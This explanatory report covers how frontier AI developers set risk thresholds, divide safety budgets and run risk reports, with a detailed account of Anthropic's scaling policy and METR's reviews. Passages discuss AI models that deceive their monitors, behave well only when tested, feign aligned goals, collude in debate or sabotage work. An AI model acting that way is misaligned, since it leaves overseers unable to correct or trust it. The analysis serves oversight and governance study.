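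This method depends on estimating rare attacks, which is as hard here as in any other calculation of expected harm. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 80, the permitted increase ranges from 0.2 down to 0.0125 percentage points, a sixteenfold difference, so the method can't produce a precise threshold. But using it requires the company to state how much harm it accepts, and critics can dispute that figure separately from the laboratory evidence.

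Google defines its misuse thresholds by how much expected harm a capability would add, and it uses rough estimates of harm to decide which CBRN scenarios deserve the most attention. It makes no such estimates for AI research, because the scenarios are abstract and have no precedent, so it sets those thresholds by overall judgement.

### Dangers that depend on a model's inclinations

Capability thresholds suit misuse risks because a developer can safely assume that someone wants to do harm, so whether harm follows depends largely on what the model can help that person do. Loss of control also depends on how the model tends to behave without a malicious user. A capability test would give the same score to two models that are equally able to deceive the people monitoring them, even if only one ever tries to.

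Low scores on capability tests are still evidence that a model is safe, whatever its inclinations, provided that it was not holding back. Google argues that a model could do severe damage by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it had basic situational awareness (knowledge of the setting it runs in) and stealth at the level of the best humans. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth.

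Once a model can evade its overseers, the developer needs evidence about its inclinations. That evidence is weaker than evidence about its abilities, because the abilities that make misbehaviour dangerous also help a model recognise a test and behave well during it. Google's newer tracked level applies when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including for risky uses inside the company, and may accept it if the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. Google doesn't say how unlikely this must be or what evidence would be enough.

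A model's inclinations can also change while its abilities stay the same. For example, further training might make it more deceptive. Google requires a new capability assessment of a later version only if its performance has materially improved, so worse behaviour alone might not trigger one. The periodic reviews partly address this problem for models that have already reached the tracked level. A developer could detect more of these changes by repeating its tests of behaviour after every substantial round of training.

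### When a rival releases a similar model without safeguards

Even a clear threshold may not determine what a company does, because several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. They argue that if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, the marginal risk from a second one may be small.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, examined these clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It found that at least six of the 13 organisations with frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. By May 2025, the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had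 passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

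The argument for such clauses is that a careful company that loses its customers to a careless one may have made nobody safer. Williams and colleagues agree that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline, which is unusual in other industries. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

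A company would also struggle to show that the argument applies. It has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, but Anthropic could not settle that question about its own Opus 4. It also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but companies keep some of their safeguards secret. Even if both are true, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The last condition is the least likely to hold, since one model may be good at a step where the other fails.

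For other harms, the risks add up more directly. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people if more people use it, whatever its competitors do. If each of two models independently had a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 1.99 percent, almost double the risk from one model alone, so the second developer can't excuse the risk it adds by pointing to the first.

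Small increases can also build up. Suppose each company accepts a model that is 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level, even though no company has accepted more than a 10 percent increase. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this process, but a company could keep that promise by being only slightly more protective than the least careful developer.

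Google's 2026 framework does not require it to announce such a change or to remain stricter than the rival. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider that another public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards. Google does not list this factor among those it considers when deciding whether to release models that might escape control, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

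For security against theft, however, Google allows the comparison in every area, including AI research. The argument is stronger for theft because a thief who can take a similar model from a rival with weaker security gains less by stealing Google's. But this holds only if the two models are similar and the thief knows which company is easier to rob. A company with poor security has reason to hide it.

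## Dividing a limited budget among safeguards

A model may cross the thresholds for two dangers at once, and the developer must then divide its money, staff and computing power between them. The best division depends on how much expected harm each safeguard removes for the resources it uses, so the larger danger doesn't necessarily come first or get the larger share.

In an invented example, a developer faces risks A, B and C, with expected harms of 100, 60 and 20. It has a budget of 10 and can choose from four safeguards:

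| Safeguard | Cost | Effect | Harm removed | Harm removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 5 | Cuts A by 10% | 10 | 2 |
| For B | 5 | Cuts B by 50% | 30 | 6 |
| For C | 4 | Cuts C by 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Shared | 5 | Cuts all three by 10% | 18 | 3.6 |

A developer that started with the largest risk would buy the safeguards for A and B and remove 40 units of harm. If it started with the highest figure in the last column, it would buy the safeguards for B and C and remove 46 units, at a cost of only 9. Risk C is a fifth the size of A, but its safeguard removes more harm than A's and costs less.

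A company should compare safeguards by how much harm each prevents per unit of whatever resource runs out first. If it has plenty of money but only six biosecurity specialists, it should measure the harm prevented per week of the specialists' time.

### When safeguards interact

Choosing by the last column guarantees the best result only if a developer can buy any amount of each safeguard and no safeguard changes the effect of another. Neither is true here. The safeguards for B and C leave 1 unit of the budget that can't buy anything. The safeguard for B and the shared one use the whole budget, and their figures in the table add up to 48, more than 46.

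However, that sum counts some harm twice. Once B's own safeguard has cut B's harm from 60 to 30, the shared safeguard's 10 percent removes only 3 from B instead of 6. The correct total is 45, so the safeguards for B and C are better by 1. A developer therefore has to compare whole packages. This is easy with four safeguards, which make only 16 combinations, but 20 safeguards make more than a million. One shortcut is to buy the best safeguard, recalculate what the others would now add, repeat, and test a few swaps at the end.

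Some safeguards are worth more together than separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring mainly detects problems, so its value depends on whether an alert leads to a timely response, such as human review or restricted access. A response team, in turn, may not know when to act without monitoring. Either would look like a poor use of the budget alone, so the developer should assess them as one safeguard.

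The lead of 1 also depends on the estimate for A. If the true value of A is above 110, 10 percent more than the estimate, the package with the shared safeguard removes more harm. If it is 200, that package removes 55, while the safeguards for B and C still remove 46. Nobody can estimate a catastrophic risk to within 10 percent, so the developer can't tell from these figures which package is better.

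### Leaving the largest risk untouched

The safeguards for B and C leave A unchanged, although A makes up more than half of the total harm. Safety engineers would object to this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power identify hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, and control the hazards from the start of development until the system is retired.

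If the developer set a separate limit for each risk, good results on B and C could not make up for a failure on A. If A's limit were 90, the developer would have to buy either A's own safeguard or the shared one. If the limit were 80, even buying both would not be enough, because A would still be at 81. The developer would then need a larger budget or a better safeguard, or it would have to hold the model back.

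Ziosi and colleagues also describe a more permissive principle, "globally at least equivalent", which allows an organisation to accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. They found that developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and often don't explain how to combine the results. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

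Accepting more of one risk to reduce another is reasonable when the harms are similar and people can recover from them, as with two kinds of fraud. It is much harder to defend when the increased risk is of an irreversible catastrophe, because a reduction in theft would not compensate anyone for it.

### Layers that fail together

Developers often use several safeguards against the same harm, an approach called defence in depth. As the example of the two filters showed, a second safeguard can, for the same cost, either cut the share of harmful requests that get through from 10 percent to 1 percent or add nothing because it misses the same requests as the first.

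Whether safeguards fail independently matters more as the number of layers grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always coincide.

A weaker layer can therefore be the better purchase. Suppose a developer already has a filter that misses 10 percent of dangerous requests. Adding a second filter that also misses 10 percent, but shares half of its misses with the first, would let 5 percent through both. Adding a human check that misses 40 percent, independently of the filter, would let only 4 percent through. The developer has to test each candidate layer on the requests that the existing filter misses, because an overall success rate doesn't show how the failures overlap.

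Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three cheapest techniques were training on human ratings, training on another AI model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including very large or sudden jumps in ability and models that pretend to share their developers' goals. These techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models, which makes them cheap but also leads them to share so many weaknesses.

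Two other techniques complemented each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that represent concepts such as honesty. According to the comparison, it could work in several conditions where debate would fail, such as when the two debaters collude. However, both could fail if a model learned to behave well in training but misapplied what it learned elsewhere. The only one of the seven techniques without that weakness was building a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable, so companies would have little incentive to choose it.

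These results come from reasoning about the techniques rather than from experiments. They show which conditions could defeat a technique, but not how likely each condition is. They are a good reason to test whether safeguards fail together, but are too uncertain to determine how to divide a budget.

### Weak evidence that safeguards work

Every calculation so far assumes that the developer knows how much each safeguard reduces a risk. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on this "severely limited" for frontier AI, because many safeguards are new and have little or no record of real-world use.

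Removing dangerous material from training data seems able to prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but determined users can often restore it with further training or carefully written prompts. In one public contest, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

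Other industries by default prefer a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, and finally warnings and instructions, because people can defeat a guard or ignore a warning. An AI developer with no figures for comparing safeguards could follow the same order, starting with what a model learns and using filters and user guidance only for the danger that remains. But filtering training data has had mixed results, so the earliest measure will not always be the most reliable.

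### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Risk managers can compare options using cost-benefit analysis, which weighs expected gains against losses, or multi-criteria analysis, which gives a weight to each of several goals. Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, tests each option against many possible futures to find one that does acceptably well in most of them.

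Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the suitability of these methods for frontier AI "remains largely untested". They consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for decisions that involve high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. They also warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, particularly when an organisation uses them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. They leave the choice of method as an open problem.

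The invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the developer knows only that A is either 100 or 200. Regret is the difference between the harm a package removes and the harm the best package would have removed:

| Package | Removed if A is 100 | Removed if A is 200 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 46 | 46 | 9 |
| B and shared | 45 | 55 | 1 |
| A and B | 40 | 50 | 6 |

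To choose the package with the **greatest expected reduction**, the developer multiplies each possible result by its probability, adds the products for each package, and picks the highest total. The package with the shared safeguard has the highest total if the chance that A is 200 is greater than 10 percent. This rule uses everything the developer knows, but it needs a probability that may be little more than a guess.

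Under **least worst-case regret**, the developer picks the package whose largest regret is smallest, which is again B and the shared safeguard. The developer doesn't need to know how likely each value of A is, but must decide which values are possible. If A could also be as low as 10, the largest regret for this package would rise from 1 to 10, and the developer would instead pick the safeguards for B and C, whose largest regret would be 9. Someone who wanted a particular result could get it by adding or removing an extreme case.

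**A minimum share for every severe risk.** If every risk must get some protection, the developer again has to choose B and the shared safeguard, because separate safeguards for all three risks would cost 14. If A is 100, this package removes only 1 less than the best one. But if the rule requires at least half of the budget to go to safeguards specific to A, the best package it allows is A and B, which removes 6 less than the best package overall. A minimum share keeps developers from neglecting a risk when its estimate is too low, but it can also force them to pay for a safeguard that hardly works.

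**Paying for information first.** Measuring A's size before choosing safeguards would be worth little here. Even a free, always accurate study would raise the expected reduction by at most 0.9, because the package with the shared safeguard is already close to the best in both cases. If the study cost 1, the developer could no longer afford that package, so the result could not change its decision.

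A trial of A's safeguard could be worth much more. Suppose A is 100, and its safeguard has a 25 percent chance of cutting it by 40 percent and otherwise does nothing. The expected cut is still 10 percent, so without a trial the developer would buy the safeguards for B and C and remove 46. If a free trial showed that A's safeguard worked, the developer could buy it with B's and remove 70. The trial would raise the expected reduction from 46 to 52, or to 48.5 if it took 1 from the budget.

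For a severe risk of uncertain size, the regret rule and a modest minimum share are sensible checks on an expected-harm ranking. In this example, both lead to choosing the package with the shared safeguard, because it is much better if A is large and only slightly worse if A is small. Spending on information first is worthwhile when the information could change the decision and the developer can safely wait for it.

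### How large the budget should be

These rules assume a fixed budget, but a company can also move resources from other work into safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50 percent of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Gan compares two sources of extra safety research by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose.

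Stronger models still arrive on schedule if the extra computing power is taken from customers. Taking it from the development of stronger models gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main scenario, customers are the better source if they would get more than 63.5 percent of the computing power once the period of rapid progress ended. Below that level, it is better to slow the development of stronger models as well.

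Gan also found that the company should use more of the extra resources early, because early findings can reduce all later danger. In a scenario that starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, shifting resources from customers to early safety research lowers it to 51 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about the danger and about how well safety research works, so they are not forecasts. Gan also used the regret rule to choose a fixed share for safety before anyone knew how productive the research would be. Committing early had little downside unless the safety research also made models more capable.

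In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on aligning superintelligent AI. A pledge like this guarantees a total for safety research but does not reserve any of it for a particular risk.

### Which research experts would fund

Researchers have tried to estimate the value of safety work per dollar by asking experts. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas. The specialists rated from 1 to 5 whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

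The top-ranked area was predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow (21.25), followed by testing whether models can help with CBRN weapons (20.22). Six of the top ten areas involved better tests of dangerous abilities. Tests don't remove harm by themselves, so these experts were largely recommending that funders pay for information first.

The exact order is unreliable. Only three people rated the CBRN tests on each question, and if one of them had given one point less for importance, the tests would have fallen from second to fifth. The scores are also only a rough substitute for harm reduced per unit of cost, because a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm prevented as a rating of 2.

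The $10 million limit also puts large projects at a disadvantage. Controlling access to models and strengthening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for progress within that budget. A $100 million programme might still prevent more harm per dollar than a $10 million one, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for this kind of security work.

### Where published research goes

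Published papers show a different pattern. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Their categories don't match the survey's exactly, but a rough comparison is possible:

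| Area | Experts' score | Company papers (of 80) | Conference papers (of 2,182) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 17.5 | 19 | 761 |
| Safety in groups of AI systems | 17.6 to 18.4 | 0 | 19 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 17.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 19.1 to 20.2 | 9 | 11 |

The experts gave interpretability and the safety of groups of AI systems very similar scores, but the conferences published 40 times as many papers on interpretability. This suggests that the distribution of papers has little to do with what these experts would fund next. It doesn't prove that interpretability gets too much attention, because a difficult field may need more papers to make the same progress.

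Paper counts also miss a lot of work. Companies report many tests of dangerous abilities in the documents that accompany new models, and they keep some research private to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers. The 28 conference papers that Silva found on control, scheming, dangerous abilities and biological risk are therefore a poor measure of how much companies spend on these problems.

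Which topics appear neglected also depends on how safety is defined. Silva used a narrow definition, close to that of developers' frameworks, to show that it leaves out racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 papers mentioned race. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, used a broader definition and found that discrimination and hate speech were among the most popular topics. They found a gap in research on harm to users' thinking and mental health, which only 10 of about 18,000 papers addressed in 2025.

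Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at problems that appear once people use a product. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers they studied covered high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medicine and finance. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), based on the papers cited in 37 reviews, argues that security researchers may have too little incentive to develop defences compared with attacks.

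Commercial incentives probably explain part of this distribution. The largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, with 39 percent of the papers, was better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies favour problems that regulators already cover, that affect sales, or that are easy to see and measure, and that universities often follow the companies' lead. These are their own impressions, and nobody has yet measured how much each factor matters.

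Outside funders can take these incentives into account. Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that companies had little reason to expand: the safety of groups of AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and small models that researchers make deceptive to test safeguards on them. Governments and charities that paid for this work would be less likely to duplicate what companies already do, and more likely to find safeguards that don't fail in the same way.

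## How Anthropic moved from fixed thresholds to risk reports

Until February 2026, capability thresholds determined which safeguards Anthropic needed. Anthropic now assesses each major danger every few months, publishes its reasoning and decides case by case what to do. It made the change while its staff were struggling to apply one of the old thresholds.

### How version 2 worked

Version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, paired Capability Thresholds with Required Safeguards. The AI Safety Levels, which had described both models and protections, now described only protections. Anthropic could therefore strengthen its protections against one danger without moving the whole model into a higher class.

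Anthropic ran a full assessment when effective compute (training power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. The interval was originally three months, but that left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. After each assessment, staff had to make a case that the model was far enough from each threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy the model without the required safeguards.

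In 2023, Anthropic had required stronger protection for models that could replicate autonomously, but it now required only more testing and faster preparation. It also added a threshold for AI research, because a model that sped up this research could create dangers faster than evaluators could assess them. In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

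### The threshold that Anthropic struggled to rule out

Once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

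Evaluators can test whether a model completes a set task, but a junior researcher's job also includes choosing what to try next and working on one project for months. When a model passes most of the set tasks, evaluators have to rely more on opinion to decide whether it could do the whole job.

Anthropic supplemented that opinion with a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that AI R&D-4 would have required without declaring that the model had reached that threshold. This was a sensible way to handle an ambiguous result, but the threshold no longer determined whether Anthropic did the work.

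Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, describe a further problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That incentive can more easily influence a subjective assessment than a test score.

### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

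The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon, made by people with basic technical training | Keep the level 3 safeguards or better | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
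| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND security level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, inclinations and monitoring | Show that sabotage won't irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
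| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and test models' behaviour | Show that users, thieves, company insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research. Its plan for automated research is the longest of the four, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the plan focuses on theft and misuse, which does little about the central threat of rapid, uncontrolled growth in the models' own abilities.

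Under the recommendations, developers would make a "strong argument" rather than follow a fixed list of controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for abilities that don't exist yet. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic would presumably judge its own argument, and that even people who trust it to do so may not trust its competitors to do the same.

Version 3.0 also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so Anthropic no longer had to rule out that its models had reached it. The company had reported two weeks earlier that ruling this out was hard. The only threshold left for AI research was the higher one, the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic said it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, and Mowshowitz wanted one between Opus 4.6's abilities and a doubling of the pace. Without one, a model could speed up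 research by 80 percent and still not trigger the plan for automated research.

### Goals with dates but no fixed budget

Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. The company hopes that publishing them will help with work that is otherwise difficult to "prioritize and resource" because it needs several departments and can conflict with commercial aims.

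Mowshowitz lists several of Anthropic's goals, including a plan for policymakers by July 2026, fully automated investigations of attacks by January 2027, and better security across the company by July 2027. Anthropic set most of these dates based on its expectation that automated research could arrive as early as the start of 2027. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two goals by launching its "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards.

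Launching a project is much easier than making a model secure against a hostile state, so early successes are weak evidence of how much risk remains. But the roadmap does give outsiders dates to check. Anthropic may revise the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't achieve them.

### Who decides, and who checks

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company estimates the residual risk from each threat model, and it also has to state whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the risks.

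The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. A report can influence a release, but no rating automatically stops one.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and the report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Under rules in effect since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

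An appendix on competitors adds three conditional promises:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
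- If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Mowshowitz points out that the list omits what he considers the most likely case, a close race with a strong competitor whose safety measures are worse. Anthropic has said it may pause in circumstances not on the list, but it has not promised to pause in such a race.

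### How the thresholds changed by July 2026

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in its first five months. The 26 May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model reached that threshold if it significantly helped groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

A model now meets the threshold if it could help a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities complete weapons work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. However, the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

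The revision therefore made the threshold easier to reach in one way and harder in another. A model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 would now meet the threshold, although it might not have before. A model that saved an expert team a year of work on a far deadlier weapon, but couldn't replace the specialist, might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. Anthropic said the new wording reflected the threat better. That is plausible if a lack of specialists is the main obstacle, but a team that already has one could still gain a great deal from a model below the threshold.

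The automated research threshold changed twice. Anthropic's version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives two ways to reach it. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

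Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods each improved training threefold in a normal year, their combined effect would be ninefold. Two such years would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the rate would require roughly that much in one year.

AI could also double the speed of research without meeting this test. For example, if other sources of progress slowed so much that models would otherwise improve at half the usual rate, AI help might only bring the rate back to normal. Anthropic decided in July that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company admits this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

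### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the same four dangers as the policy. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compares its ratings with February's. The risk from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, but to no higher than "low", because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous material. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before.

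Part of the uncertainty came from Model 2, which Anthropic used internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident about Model 2's abilities because the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic therefore had the same problem at the higher threshold that it had described in February with AI R&D-4.

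Readers can't tell from these ratings which danger Anthropic would address first. Misalignment and automated research have the same rating, and a one-word rating can cover different combinations of probability and severity, as a cell in a risk matrix does. The policy requires an assessment of each threat model and of the overall risk, but it doesn't require Anthropic to rank the threat models or explain how it divides staff and computing power among them. Readers can therefore see that concern about misalignment has grown, but they can't see whether the team working on it has grown too.

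Some dangers have no rating because they are not among the four. Version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological weapons as well as cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously assessed without setting a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the change and suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Mowshowitz was surprised that cyber operations were dropped, since OpenAI and Google both treat them as a core risk. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, which may still address dangers missing from the risk report. The policy requires each report to give the criteria for choosing threat models, which would be a natural place to explain the omissions.

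Despite these limits, Mowshowitz, one of the policy's strongest critics, now finds the reports useful. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it could have kept to itself. One example is the classifier gap, which made the company's earlier rating look too favourable and would have been very hard for an outsider to discover.

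### What METR found

The testing group METR has repeatedly checked Anthropic's reasoning. In May 2026, it concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). METR's objections included the rigour of the overall argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short assessment of that section of the August report, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

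METR had much better access for two reviews it published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

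They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main evidence was an index combining many test results, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

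The threshold is a doubling, so these results are too uncertain to show which side of it Anthropic was on, but they are strong evidence that the company was close. Even experts with weeks of access could measure the quantity only this roughly, so a precise factor of two is a poor threshold for it.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold measures how fast AI is improving, and faster progress may signal danger long before any model can cause a disaster.

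*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was technically consistent with the private estimate, but it left out the most important uncertainty, which was whether the factor exceeded two.

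Anthropic also limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, so outsiders have an independent judgement, which is worth much more than the company's word alone, but they can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

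### Crossing the threshold on a forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The July policy's wording allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

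Anthropic had not met the threshold by the other route. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Its observations were from September, and it published them on 9 November.

Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to build safeguards that take long to develop, but it also makes it less clear what the policy requires. The rules on external review and competitors apply to highly capable models, and a forecast about future models doesn't identify which existing model, if any, has crossed the threshold. Even if a model had clearly crossed it, the policy would require a pause only under the conditions in the appendix on competitors.

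The announcement fits the argument that Anthropic would be more candid about thresholds if crossing them had milder consequences for the company. But it is weak evidence, because METR had just made the acceleration public and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks.

### Honesty and broken promises

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. They changed their minds after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the commitment but used its exception for competitors, which would have encouraged it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow.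 They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

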